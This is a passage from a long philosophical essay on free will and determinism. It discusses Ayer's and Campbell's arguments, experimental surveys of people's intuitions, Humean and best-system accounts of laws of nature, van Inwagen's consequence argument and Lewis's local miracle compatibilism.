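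Ayer gives three reasons why we find this hard to accept. We confuse causation with logical entailment, as though the cause contained the effect. We think of all causes on the model of pushing and striking, a habit that *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* (Ismael, 2007) also traces to the experience of acting on things. And we still partly hold an old picture of one thing having authority over another, so we imagine an unhappy effect trying to escape from its cause, which Ayer calls "only metaphor".

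According to Ayer, I could have acted otherwise if I would have done so had I chosen to, if my action was voluntary in the way a kleptomaniac's theft is not, and if nobody compelled me to choose as I did. He thinks the question describes an apparent conflict that comes from the metaphor of causes compelling their effects, but he does not call the question meaningless.

But none of his three conditions mentions regularities. Even if causes produced their effects by some real power, the ordinary thief's resolutions would still make a difference to what he does, and there would still be no pistol at his head. If freedom is only the absence of constraint, as the third step of the argument holds, the thief is free whether or not the regularity theory is true. The theory helps to explain why people confuse causation with compulsion, but the argument depends mostly on the third step.

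### Whether he could have chosen otherwise

C. A. Campbell, a Glasgow philosopher and libertarian, attacked that step in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (1951). He accepted Schlick's distinction between the two kinds of law but denied that it mattered. People usually worry about determinism because, if every action is a link in an unbroken chain of causes, it seems that nobody could ever have acted otherwise. That may be a mistake, but people can make it without thinking that the laws of nature give orders.

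Campbell's own argument starts from blame. We blame a man only for failing to do what he ought to have done, and if he ought to have done it, he could have done it. So if we blame him, we imply that he could have done something he did not do. Campbell thinks this cannot be true if the causes of the man's action form an unbroken chain.

The usual reply was that "could have acted otherwise" is implicitly conditional. Moore (1912), in *Ethics*, suggested that it often means "would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to", though he did not claim to be sure that this is all we mean by free will. On this reading, determinism is compatible with being able to act otherwise. Even if the past and the laws entail that Fred has toast, it may still be true that he would have skipped it if he had chosen to.

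Campbell agrees that we sometimes care whether a person could have acted otherwise if he had chosen to. If a man breaks his leg at one o'clock, we do not blame him for missing an appointment at two, because he could not have kept it even if he had chosen to. But a liar can nearly always tell the truth if he chooses, so we do not need to ask about that. We can still sensibly ask whether he could have acted otherwise, and Campbell concludes that we are then asking whether he could have *chosen* otherwise, given his actual character and situation. Saying that he would have chosen otherwise if his character had been different does not answer this question, since we are blaming him as the person he was.

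He also attacks Schlick's account of responsibility. Punishing a dog that runs off with its master's chops may well improve its motives, but we do not think the dog is morally responsible. Historians hold the dead responsible for a great deal, although we can no longer influence them. We make allowances for a criminal who had a terrible childhood without asking whether punishment would work better or worse on him than on other people.

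These examples count against Schlick's theory of punishment more than against compatibilism. Campbell says that we excuse the dog because we think its action was part of a chain of causes. But we could instead excuse it because it has no idea of property or wrongdoing, and we would hardly blame it if we learned that some of its brain processes were random. Bonicalzi defends Schlick against the example of the dead, arguing that his theory requires only that the person on whom the motives acted could in principle be found. Campbell had considered such a reading and thought it inconsistent with Schlick's interest in controlling future conduct.

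The liar is a harder case for compatibilists. They can reply that we do not ordinarily judge what people can do by holding everything about them fixed. Someone who knows French can speak it now, even if he is silent and has no reason to speak. If he also had to be able to speak it with exactly the same thoughts, desires and reasons that keep him silent, that would be more like an accident than an ability. So, they say, the liar could have chosen otherwise if he had the ordinary capacity to weigh the reasons for telling the truth, even though he ignored them this time.

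Campbell would answer that a capacity is no use to the liar if the past and the laws of nature ruled out his using it. The two sides disagree about which facts we should hold fixed when we say what someone can do. They would still disagree about this if they both accepted every definition in Hume's essay and every sentence of Schlick's about planets.

### A will that is itself unfree

A related problem concerns people who act as they choose but seem unable to choose differently. In an exchange with Bruce Aune in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982), Keith Lehrer describes a man who is offered a bowl of small red sweets. They remind him of drops of blood, and because of a pathological aversion he cannot bring himself to take one. Moore's conditional may still be true, since nothing is wrong with the man's hands and he would have taken a sweet if he had chosen to. Yet it seems that he could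 not have taken one.

Ayer's kleptomaniac steals even if he resolves not to. A harder case is a kleptomaniac who can never form that resolution. Nobody threatens either man, and no obstacle prevents him from doing what he chooses. If freedom is only the absence of external force, both are free, which hardly anyone believes. Schlick recognized that compulsion could be internal and explained it by the failure of threats to deter the compulsive, but this makes the compulsive's freedom depend on how well other people can control him.

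Compatibilists have better replies. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he acts against the second desire, so his will is not free. The ordinary thief has no such conflict. Other compatibilists look at what the person would do if his reasons changed. The thief would probably leave the goods alone if he were offered a well-paid job or if there were a policeman in the shop, but the kleptomaniac might take them anyway. Both differences can exist in a deterministic world, and a regularity theorist can describe them as different patterns among motives, reasons and actions.

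This reply also helps with the liar, because it makes "he could have chosen otherwise" a claim about the man himself and not about a better man. But it changes the third step of the argument. "Forced" now covers desires that a person disowns and desires that his reasons cannot influence, and philosophers must argue about which of these matters and why. John Hospers, writing in Hook's collection *Determinism and Freedom in the Age of Modern Science* (1958), thought psychoanalysis had shown that far more of our behaviour is like the compulsive's than we suppose. A compatibilist can answer that most people's choices do respond to reasons. An incompatibilist can grant this and deny that it is enough for freedom. So we cannot settle what the opposite of freedom is just by consulting ordinary usage, though the claim that the dispute is verbal requires that we can.

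### What people think determinism means

The older argument also includes the psychological claim that people fear determinism because they misread it. Campbell's own psychological theory was that unreflective people care only about obstacles like the broken leg, while people who have thought about science and theology want to know whether they could have chosen otherwise. Philosophers long argued about such claims from their own sense of what people say, but since the early 2000s they have run experiments.

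Nahmias, Morris, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, asked students to imagine a supercomputer that is given all the laws of nature and the state of everything in the world twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born. From these it deduces that Jeremy will rob a bank on a certain evening in 2195, and he does. Of 21 students, 76 percent said he robbed it of his own free will, and 83 percent of those who judged his responsibility said he was to blame. In other versions of the story, 68 percent said he acted freely when he saved a child, and 79 percent said so when he went jogging. In a different story, the universe starts repeatedly from the same conditions with the same laws, and each time a woman named Jill steals a necklace at the same moment. Two thirds of the students thought she stole it of her own free will.

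If these answers are typical, most people do not fear determinism. But Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got the opposite result by asking a more general question. They described Universe A, in which everything that happens, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before, and Universe B, in which human decisions are an exception. More than 90 percent of their participants thought that our universe is more like B. When asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what they do, 86 percent said no. Other participants read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside to be with his secretary, and 72 percent of them said that he was fully responsible.

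Nichols and Knobe suspected that strong feelings about Bill were distorting people's judgement. In a further experiment, 64 percent of participants held a rapist in Universe A fully responsible, but only 23 percent said the same of a tax cheat. A later meta-analysis by Feltz and Cova (2014), *Moral Responsibility and Free Will*, found that emotion has little effect on such judgements, so emotion probably cannot explain the whole difference between the answers to the general question and to the stories.

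A follower of Hume might also object to the description of Universe A, which says that, given the past, each decision *has to* happen as it does. A reader may well take this to mean that something forces the decision on the agent, not just that the past and the laws entail it. The description may therefore suggest the compulsion that Schlick and Ayer warned against.

Murray and Nahmias (2014), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, looked for a slightly different mistake, which they call "bypassing". This is the belief that in a deterministic world our reasons don't affect what we do, because the past brings about our actions whatever we think or want. Determinism implies neither this nor fatalism. Murray and Nahmias gave 249 students versions of the Universe A story or the story about Jill, and asked whether they agreed, for example, that people's decisions have no effect on what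 they end up doing. The more strongly students agreed with such statements, the less free will and responsibility they attributed to people in the story. The correlation was about −0.73, very strong for a study of this kind.

A correlation does not show which belief came first. Rose and Nichols (2013), in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, compared statistical models of such answers and found a better fit for the model in which people first conclude that nobody in the story is free and then infer that the characters' decisions have no effect. Björnsson (2014), in *Incompatibilism and "Bypassed" Agency*, suspected that participants were not reading the statements as Murray and Nahmias intended. When he also asked whether earlier events bring about actions *by way of* what people believe and want, many of those who denied responsibility agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bypassing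 explains most of the worry.

The answers that favour compatibilism have a similar problem. Nadelhoffer, Rose, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, re-examined two of the classic studies and asked participants how they had understood the stories. Many of those who called the agent free had read indeterminism into the story: they took his decision to be open, although everything before it was supposed to settle it. They were not imagining determinism, so they had not judged free will to be compatible with it. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Murry (2023), in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, found that a high proportion of participants in two further studies misunderstood determinism in some way.

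*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery, Rose and colleagues, 2019), the largest later survey, questioned 5,268 people in twenty countries. They tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he was not the ultimate source of his action or had no alternative. But in all the cultures studied, people who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well someone resists a tempting wrong answer, were more likely to think free will incompatible with determinism. This fits Campbell's guess about reflective people better than the idea that a little clear thinking removes the worry, although the test does not measure whether someone has thought about science and theology.

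The experiments therefore support part of the diagnosis. Many people do misread determinism, and some of them probably fear it for that reason. But others are untroubled by it because they misread it, so we cannot tell whether there would be fewer incompatibilists or more if everyone understood the thesis correctly. Bypassing also differs from the mistake that Schlick and Ayer described, since someone can think that causes compel us *through* our desires, or that our desires have no effect on what we do although nothing compels us.

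Even a complete explanation of why ordinary people worry would not answer Campbell's argument, because he did not claim that laws are commands or that decisions have no effects. An incompatibilist can accept that Fred's choice causes his breakfast and that the laws only describe what happens, and still ask whether Fred could have chosen differently given the same past and the same laws.

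## Whether determinism says anything if laws only describe

To ask whether someone could have chosen differently, given the same past and laws, is to assume that the laws don't depend on that choice. Swartz (2003), in *The concept of physical law*, denies this. He thinks laws are only true descriptions, and that our choices help settle which descriptions are true. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, he claims that on this view the problem of free will and determinism "cannot coherently even be posed". But he counts so many truths as laws that determinism becomes almost trivial. A Humean who wants determinism to be a real claim about the world needs a stricter account of laws.

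### Descriptions that force nothing

Swartz distinguishes the real laws of nature from the laws that scientists publish, most of which he thinks are useful approximations but strictly false. A real law is true at all times and places, whether or not anyone discovers it. It must be a universal or statistical generalisation of the form "if this, then that", mention no particular person, place or date, and not be true by logic alone. Necessitarians add that a law must be physically necessary in some way. Swartz adds no further condition, not even that a law belong to the best system, so every truth that meets these conditions is a law, and there are endlessly many of them.

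He then asks how a truth is related to the event it describes. Suppose Tom says two days before an election that Sylvia will win, and Marcus says two days after it that she won. If the voters elected her, both statements are true, but neither helped her win. Most philosophers accept this about particular truths, and so deny that the truth of "Fred will have toast tomorrow" stops him from skipping breakfast.

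Swartz thinks the same holds for laws. A white precipitate forms whenever someone mixes solutions of silver nitrate and sodium chloride, so if Efrem is mixing them now, it follows that a precipitate will form. If it is true today that the prime minister will brush her teeth tomorrow, it follows that she will. According to Swartz, the two inferences differ only in that the first has a general premise, and a general truth cannot force anything to happen if a particular one cannot.

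Swartz (1997), in *Lecture Notes on Free Will and Determinism*, illustrates this with Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. When a government prints vast amounts of paper money, people hoard gold because it keeps its value and they may need it to buy food or to flee. The law is true because they do this. Swartz asks us to think of the laws of physics in the same way. If you choose to raise your arm, a certain universal description of what you have done is true and always was, but if you choose not to, that description is false and another is true instead. He thinks we choose a great many laws simply by doing what we do, though nobody chooses the charge on the electron.

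In the book, he imagines being the only person who ever has to decide whether his society should use the same mortality tables for men and women. If he decides on shared tables, it is a law that whoever faces the decision chooses shared tables, and his choice follows from that law and the earlier circumstances. If he had decided on separate tables, a different law would have been true, and that choice would have followed just as strictly. So he can say both that his choice follows from the laws and the past and that he could have chosen differently.

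If this works, it shows that determinism leaves us free, which answers the traditional question. In the lecture notes, Swartz counts himself a compatibilist. He also clearly states the problem he says nobody can state. In the book, a visiting Martian makes much of the argument to a seminar of philosophers on Earth. Over dinner, some of the philosophers protest that they never thought of laws as forces, and they ask the Martian for a fairer account of their worry.

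The Martian first rejects the idea that if a law is necessary, the action that follows from it is necessary too. It is a necessary truth that 1,000 dollars is more than 800, but if John borrowed 1,000 dollars, it is still not necessary that he borrowed more than 800. The Martian decides that the worry really comes from the belief that laws are true independently of what happens. If they were, we could choose neither the past nor the laws, and he concludes that we would have no free will. So Swartz thinks that the question makes sense if necessitarianism is true, and that the answer is then no. He objects that the question presupposes a false view of laws, and this objection is only as strong as his own theory of them.

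### When every failure is an impossibility

Necessitarians object that his view counts far too many generalisations as laws. The moa, a large flightless bird of New Zealand, is extinct, so some moa lived longer than any other. Suppose this was Ludwig, who died of an infection at the age of twelve, and that a hunter had shot his healthy brother Johann ten minutes earlier. "No moa lives longer than twelve years" is then a true generalisation, and it has the right form because it names no particular moa. The view therefore makes it a law, even though Johann would have broken it if the hunter had missed.

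The same reasoning turns every failure into an impossibility. Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with a law. If no river of cola ever exists anywhere, then "no river consists of cola" is a law and such a river is physically impossible, although someone with enough money could presumably make one. Or suppose a meteor had destroyed all life on Earth in 1900 and no other planet ever had intelligent inhabitants. Nobody would ever have built a powered aeroplane, so powered aeroplanes would have been physically impossible. We want to say that the inventors in that world merely failed, whereas anyone who tries to build a perpetual-motion machine could not succeed.

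Swartz (1995), in *A Neo-Humean Perspective*, replies that his critics read their own meaning into "physically impossible". Necessitarians take it to mean that something in nature prevents the river in the example from existing, whereas Swartz means only that no such river ever exists, which the example already assumes.

The reply is consistent, but it gives up a distinction that people use. An investor who learns that neither a cheap flying car nor a perpetual-motion machine will ever exist may still want to know which one would have worked with more money. Swartz denies that there is any such difference, while other Humeans try to explain it, for instance by saying that the best system excludes perpetual motion but not cheap flying cars.

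Having so many laws also weakens his account of choice. When he decides on the mortality tables, other laws apply besides the one about people who face that decision. His brain and the hand that signs the order consist of ordinary particles, and the generalisations that describe them also describe countless others. By signing, he can settle whether a law is true if his decision is its only instance, but he does not settle whether those generalisations are true. The claim that laws are partly up to us has since been used to answer the consequence argument, where it needs a better defence than this example provides.

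In *Rigorous Regularism*, Ruse (1988) calls talk of creating the great truths of physics "slightly ridiculous" and no more plausible than making two and two equal four. He considers himself a compatibilist and a regularist of a sort, not a necessitarian of the kind Swartz attacks, but he believes Swartz stopped halfway through Hume's argument. Hume found no necessity in objects and then located it in the mind. Ruse thinks that we read necessity into nature and that evolution favours this habit, because creatures that did not believe fire really causes burns would not fear it. He also thinks we need this sense of necessity to tell a rational choice from a whim, and he asks who could ever blame him if he creates nature's laws.

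The comparison with arithmetic seems unfair. Nothing anyone does affects whether two and two make four, but if people stopped hoarding gold, Gresham's law would be false. Swartz gives a partial answer on blame in his lecture notes. We excuse small children because they cannot foresee the consequences of their actions, and nobody could foresee anything unless the world were fairly regular. Regularity is enough for foresight, whether or not there is any necessity behind it. Swartz concludes that responsibility requires determinism, but this goes too far. We could foresee the consequences of our actions well enough even if only most things followed dependable patterns.

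### A law for every event

Determinism itself faces a bigger problem. Swartz defines it as the claim that every event is the second member of a sequence that falls under a universal law. With so many laws, it is hard to see how any event could fail to be. He considers a series of coin tosses with no pattern. Each toss has its own place and time, which he can describe in a generalisation without naming them: whenever someone tosses a coin a certain number of seconds after a volcanic eruption that kills exactly a certain number of people, and a certain number of metres from the volcano's centre, the coin lands heads. If only one eruption ever kills that number of people, this generalisation applies to a single toss. If the toss lands tails, a matching generalisation about tails is true instead.

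John Kemeny had made a similar point about the temperature of New York City. However the temperature varies, some mathematical function gives its value at each moment. Kemeny called such a function a law and concluded that everything falls under laws. Swartz objects that this law refers to a particular city, but his own volcano example shows that such a reference is easy to avoid.

Russell (1912) had already seen the difficulty. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and replaced causes with mathematical functions. On his definition, a system is deterministic if some formula gives its state at any time from data about it at certain other times. But if a formula can be as complicated as we like, there is one for every possible history, so every history is deterministic. Steward (2021) reports in *What is Determinism?* that Russell concluded that the formulas must not mention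 time explicitly if some worlds are to count as not deterministic.

A small example shows how the problem arises, and why this restriction may not be enough. Imagine a world that contains only a coin and a clock. The clock goes up by one at each tick and never returns to an earlier reading. The coin shows heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. These generalisations are true:

1. If the clock reads 1 and the coin shows heads, then next the clock reads 2 and the coin shows tails.
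2. If the clock reads 2 and the coin shows tails, then next the clock reads 3 and the coin shows tails.
3. If the clock reads 3 and the coin shows tails, then next the clock reads 4 and the coin shows heads.
4. If the clock reads 4 and the coin shows heads, then next the clock reads 5 and the coin shows heads.
5. If the clock reads 5 and the coin shows heads, then next the clock reads 6 and the coin shows tails.

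Together with the first state, these five sentences entail everything that happens later, so if they are laws, this world is deterministic. But we could have written such a list for any order of tosses. If the fourth toss had been tails, we would have rewritten the third and fourth sentences, and the new list would have entailed the new history. This depends on the clock, which prevents any total state from occurring twice. If the world contained only the coin, heads would sometimes be followed by tails and sometimes by another heads, so no true generalisation would specify what follows heads.

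The list does not obviously break Russell's rule, because the clock is an object in the world, not a variable for time. Our universe may contain something that works like the clock. For example, if the universe keeps expanding, its total state might never repeat exactly.

Swartz describes a world in which determinism is false, though he admits that it may take "some bullying". In this world all of history repeats itself for ever, except for one series of coin tosses that nobody records and that have no effects. Whatever comes before a toss in one cycle also comes before tosses with the opposite result in other cycles, so no generalisation covers the result. On his theory, determinism is therefore not quite empty, but it excludes little more than worlds like this one.

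This explains why he can treat laws and particular truths alike. If one of the laws fits only Fred's situation tomorrow and ends in toast, the laws and the past entail that Fred will have toast, because the premises already include it. This sort of determinism should worry nobody, and the deflationary view is right about it. But Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the forces of nature and worked out what would happen without consulting a list of which events follow which.

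### What the best summary leaves open

On the best-system account, a Humean can hold that laws only describe without treating every such list as a set of laws. In a world where the clock shows a thousand readings and the coin turns over at every tick, the sentence "The clock goes up by one and the coin turns over" is very short, and together with the first state it entails the other 999 states.

In the second world, the tosses have no pattern. A list like the one above would need 999 sentences, one for each state we derive, so it would be no simpler than the history itself. A better summary is that the clock goes up by one and about half the tosses land heads. This is short and informative, but it does not entail the result of any particular toss. Therefore, only the first world is deterministic.

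Most possible histories are like the second. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of a thousand tosses, but fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ binary descriptions are 500 digits long or shorter, and each can specify at most one record. So fewer than one record in 2⁴⁹⁹ has a complete description half its length or shorter. A world has to be extraordinarily orderly for a short set of laws to entail everything in it.

A deterministic world need not look orderly. Suppose a coin shows heads when the corresponding binary digit of pi is 1, and tails when it is 0. An observer might never notice a pattern, but a short rule gives the result of every toss, so this world is deterministic. The rule refers to the clock, since we have to know which digit to look up. This is acceptable on the best-system account, because the test is how much information the rule gives for its length.

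The account gives a clear answer in most cases, but not all. With only six tosses, the list of outcomes is so short that it might belong to the best system. Someone could also invent a single word for the whole record of a thousand tosses and so state it in one line, which is one reason Lewis needed natural properties. On this account, determinism is the claim that the best summary of the Humean mosaic, together with the state of the world at one time, entails everything that happens afterwards. This is a definite claim about the pattern of events, and it may well be false.

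It also gives incompatibilists more support than Swartz's determinism does. The same few generalisations apply to stars and toasters. If these generalisations and the state of the world a century before Fred's birth entail what he has for breakfast, they do so without mentioning Fred or breakfast.

### Whether the definition leaves out the threat

Steward thinks that even this is not what people fear. She proposes replacing the definition of determinism in terms of entailment with an older one, that the facts about any one time causally, physically or naturally *necessitate* every fact about what happens later. This definition need not mention laws, since one state of the world may simply make the next one inevitable.

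She mainly argues that the standard definition of determinism can be true of a world where the past necessitates nothing. If the laws are just the best summary of everything that happens, the past and the laws may together entail the future even though nothing makes it happen. She agrees with the Humeans Helen Beebee and Kadri Vihvelin that such a world poses no threat to free will. They take this to support compatibilism, but she concludes that the definition is too weak. She thinks it removes the problem of free will before anyone can raise it.

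Steward argues that requiring the laws in the definition to be necessary would make no difference to the entailments. "This is an F" and "all Fs are Gs" entail that this is a G, with or without "necessarily" in front of the generalisation. So if determinism is the claim that these entailments hold, it does not include the claim that frightened people. We could separately assume that the laws are necessary, but the threat would then come from that assumption, and she thinks a good definition should state it openly.

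She denies that her definition automatically makes incompatibilism true. Some compatibilists believe that causes really necessitate their effects, and R. E. Hobart argued in 1934 that free will requires this. On her definition, Humeans about laws deny determinism, but they could take either side on whether it would rule out free will if it were true.

Humeans answer that the standard definition left nothing out. Vihvelin, whom Steward quotes, regards talk of the past "fixing" or "necessitating" the future as loose and misleading. If nobody can explain what necessitation adds to the pattern of events, adding it to the definition will not clarify the problem. Steward replies in part that philosophers adopted the entailment definition when empiricism had made necessity disreputable, and that many philosophers now believe in powers and governing laws again. This history is a good reason not to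 assume that necessity is nonsense, but it does not show that the idea makes sense. Steward is not confident that it does, and she grants that if it does not, this threat to free will disappears.

She also finds it hard to see why anyone would remain an incompatibilist after realising how weak the standard definition is. But some Humeans still see a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions John Earman, who holds a best-system account of laws yet ends his *Primer on Determinism* by treating free will as an important, unresolved question. Even if our actions help to make the laws what they are, it does not follow that we could have acted otherwise given the same past.

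It therefore seems better to keep the weaker definition for now. We can then check whether incompatibilists can make their case with entailment alone and, if they cannot, find the step where they rely on necessity. Steward would still be right that many people who worry about determinism have something stronger in mind.

### How far physics settles the matter

How much we can learn from physics about determinism depends on which of these claims we mean by the word. On Swartz's theory, we can learn very little. Even if nobody could ever predict when a certain radium atom will decay, a law may cover the decay, for instance that any radium atom at an exact distance in space and time from a certain sort of event decays. He accepts that there may be as many such laws as decays. If Hume was right that we observe only succession, no experiment could directly reveal the necessitation in Steward's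 definition either. We can learn most about the best-system version, because physicists also look for a few strong generalisations that fit everything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether we could find out. The disagreement is partly philosophical. Nancy Cartwright, Bas van Fraassen and John Dupré think nature has no universal, exceptionless laws. If they are right, determinism is false however we interpret quantum mechanics.

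Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, argue that physics counts heavily against determinism. They point out that determinism requires the world to be in a definite state at every moment. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, however, the more definite a particle's position is, the less definite its momentum is. They take this to be a limit on how things are, not only on what we can measure, and in support they cite the energy that remains in a system even at absolute zero. If the particles stopped completely, their positions and momenta would both be exact, which the principle forbids. They also argue that quantum systems develop in a genuinely indeterministic way.

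This evidence is less decisive than they suggest. In Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics, every particle has an exact position at all times, yet the theory makes the same predictions as the indeterministic version. We therefore cannot use an observation that both versions predict, such as the energy left at absolute zero, to decide which is true. Physicists may still prefer the indeterministic version for other reasons, such as the difficulty of reconciling Bohm's theory with relativity. For a Humean, these are reasons to think that one system is better overall than another.

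Many philosophers accept that determinism is strictly false but think the world is close enough to deterministic for the worry about free will to remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary world where new particles appear at random, but only once every thousand years in a region a thousand light years in radius. Determinism is false there, but hardly anyone's life would be different if it were true.

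Potter and colleagues reject the claim that quantum indeterminacy practically vanishes in things as large as brain cells. They reply that physicists have never established that large objects behave deterministically, and assume it only because it is convenient. They also reject the claim that random quantum events occasionally disturb a brain that otherwise works deterministically, much as a single radioactive decay can move the needle of a Geiger counter. They think instead that indefiniteness is everywhere, so a person's present state and the laws of physics always leave many futures possible.

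They conclude that philosophers should stop organising the debate around determinism. If many futures are always physically possible, we should ask where control comes from, that is, how a person does what she chose to do and prevents all the other possible outcomes, rather than where the freedom to do otherwise comes from.

This advice concerns which question deserves attention, and it does not make the old question meaningless. We can ask whether free will could exist in a deterministic world even if ours is not one. John Fischer, whom Potter and colleagues quote, has a particular reason to ask, because he does not think our view of ourselves as responsible should depend on what physicists discover. The new question may also lead back to the old one. If a person controls what she does because her reasons settle which of the possible outcomes occurs, a compatibilist will ask why it matters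 that the other outcomes were possible.

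## The consequence argument and what it assumes about laws

If determinism is only a claim about what the past and the laws entail, incompatibilists need an argument from it to the conclusion that we lack free will. The consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen developed in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), is meant to do this. *Are we free to make the laws?* (Loew and Hüttemann 2022) quotes his informal version. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. But neither the laws nor what happened before our birth is up to us, so their consequences, including what we do now, are not up to us either.

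The consequence argument has two premises besides determinism: the fixity of the past and the fixity of the laws. Loew and Hüttemann compare the situation to being chained to a heavy object. Someone who cannot break the chain is stuck only if he also cannot move the object. Similarly, the past and the laws together entail Fred's toast, and he cannot change that entailment, but this takes away his freedom only if he can do nothing about the past or the laws.

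### Seven lines about breakfast

Van Inwagen also gave a formal version of the argument, which shows exactly what the conclusion depends on. As before, P describes the whole world a century before Fred's birth, L states all the laws, and T states that Fred has toast tomorrow. Van Inwagen (1975) required that a description of the world at one time should not, by itself, logically imply anything about other times. Otherwise P could include "there is a man whose great-grandson will eat toast", and we could derive facts about later times without using any laws.

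The other symbols are:

- *p & q* means that p and q are both true.
- *p → q* means that if p is true, q is true.
- *□p* means that p is necessarily true, so that it could not have been false in any circumstances.
- *Np* means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p.

Van Inwagen uses two rules of inference. Rule alpha lets us infer Np from □p. For example, no one has a choice about whether seven is prime, because it has to be. Rule beta lets us infer Nq from Np and N(p → q). Suppose that no one has a choice about whether the sun sets tonight, or about whether the sky darkens if it does. Then no one has a choice about whether the sky darkens.

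Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out the derivation, which for Fred's breakfast goes as follows:

1. □((P & L) → T), from determinism.
2. □(P → (L → T)), from line 1.
3. N(P → (L → T)), from line 2 by alpha.
4. NP, the fixity of the past.
5. N(L → T), from lines 3 and 4 by beta.
6. NL, the fixity of the laws.
7. NT, from lines 5 and 6 by beta.

Line 2 rearranges line 1, since "if P and L, then T" means the same as "if P, then if L, then T". This is a necessary truth, so no one has a choice about it (line 3). No one has a choice about P either, so no one has a choice about the fact that if the laws are true, Fred has toast (line 5). And since no one has a choice about the laws, no one, including Fred, has a choice about whether he has toast. The same argument applies to any other truth, so if determinism is true, no one has ever had a choice about anything.

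Causes and compulsion do not appear in the argument, so Schlick and Ayer's point that causes do not compel us does not answer it. The argument also avoids the mistake that Swartz's Martian warned against, which is to conclude that Fred's breakfast is necessary. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the rules or premises.

### The coin that nobody tossed

Fischer and Ravizza, in *When the Will is Free*, discuss incompatibilists who think no one could reasonably dispute the premises or alpha, so the argument's success depends on beta. But in 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that beta is invalid. They first pointed out that alpha and beta together allow us to infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then p and q. By alpha, no one has a choice about this truth. We then apply beta twice, first with Np and then with Nq, to get N(p & q).

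Suppose that I could toss a coin but don't. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. I have no choice about p, because I can't make the coin land heads, and no choice about q, because I can't make it land tails. But I do have a choice about whether p and q are both true, because I could make one of them false by tossing the coin. So Np and Nq are true, but N(p & q) is false. Since alpha seems beyond doubt, beta must be invalid.

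Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the meaning of N. In his new version, a truth is "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to act so that it *might* have been false. If I had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so the truth that it did not land heads is not untouchable. The same holds for tails, so the counterexample fails.

The failure of one counterexample does not rule out others, and van Inwagen was less confident of the new rule than he had once been of the old one. Hausmann, however, proves that the new rule is valid. He uses an equivalent definition from Michael Huemer, on which a truth is untouchable if it would still be true whichever of the things people are able to do anyone did. Suppose that p and "if p, then q" are both untouchable. If someone did any one of the things she is able to do, both would still be true. Together they entail q, so q would be true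 as well. Since this holds for every such action, q is untouchable. Apart from ordinary logic, the proof needs only the principle that if certain things would be true in some situation, whatever follows from them would be true there too.

The repair makes line 6 a stronger claim, that L would still be true whatever anyone did, out of all the things people are able to do. As the coin example shows, a truth can be one that nobody has a choice about in van Inwagen's original sense without being untouchable. People readily agree that the laws of nature are not up to them, but they may not have thought about whether the laws are untouchable in this technical sense. Hausmann leaves open whether line 6 is true. He quotes Alexander Pruss, who concluded from a similar proof that philosophers should stop arguing about rules like beta and argue instead about whether the distant past and the laws are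 up to us.

### Lewis's small miracle

David Lewis had already attacked the premise about laws in 1981, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* Suppose determinism is true and Fred had toast but was able to skip it. If he had skipped it, either the remote past would have been different or some actual law would have been false. Lewis chose the second option because of his theory of counterfactuals.

According to that theory, what would have happened is what does happen in the possible worlds most like ours. *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (Beebee 2003) explains how Lewis measures likeness. He gives the most weight to avoiding large and widespread violations of our laws, then to keeping particular facts exactly the same over as much of space and time as possible, and then to avoiding even small violations.

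Beebee imagines that she stays at her desk for half an hour, and asks what would have happened if she had been at the pub after ten minutes. In one possible world, she sits at her desk until the last tenth of a second, vanishes, and reappears in the doorway of the pub. In another, a few extra neurons fire after five minutes, she suddenly wants a beer, and she walks to the pub. History matches ours for longer in the first world, but only because a vast number of molecules jump. The second world involves a much smaller violation of our laws and so is more like ours.

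Lewis calls such a violation a "miracle". It conflicts with our laws but not with the laws of the world where it happens, since no event can break the laws of its own world. So if Fred had skipped breakfast, history would have been the same until shortly before he decided, a few of his neurons would then have fired differently, and everything afterwards would have followed our laws. L would have been false, because our laws and the earlier history rule out that firing.

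It may seem to follow that Fred can work miracles if he can skip breakfast, but Lewis distinguishes two abilities:

- A person has the *strong* ability if she can do something that would itself break a law, or would cause something else to break one.
- She has the *weak* ability if she can do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken, though not by her act or its effects.

Fred would need what Lewis calls the strong ability to throw a stone faster than light, because the act would itself break a law of nature. Lewis thinks nobody has that ability. Fred needs only the weak ability to skip breakfast, which is the ability to do something that would require a law to have been broken. If he skipped it, the law-breaking event would be a firing of neurons before he acted, so his act would neither break the law nor cause it to be broken.

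Lewis therefore finds the premise about laws ambiguous. If it means that no one has the strong ability, it is true, but the conclusion does not follow. Fred's inability to outrun light, for example, does not show that he has to eat toast. If it means that no one has even the weak ability, the conclusion follows, but Lewis thinks the premise is false. Incompatibilists often support the premise with examples such as faster-than-light travel, but these count only against the strong ability. Hausmann's proof does not help them either. If Fred was able to skip breakfast, and a law would have been false if he had, then that law is not untouchable.

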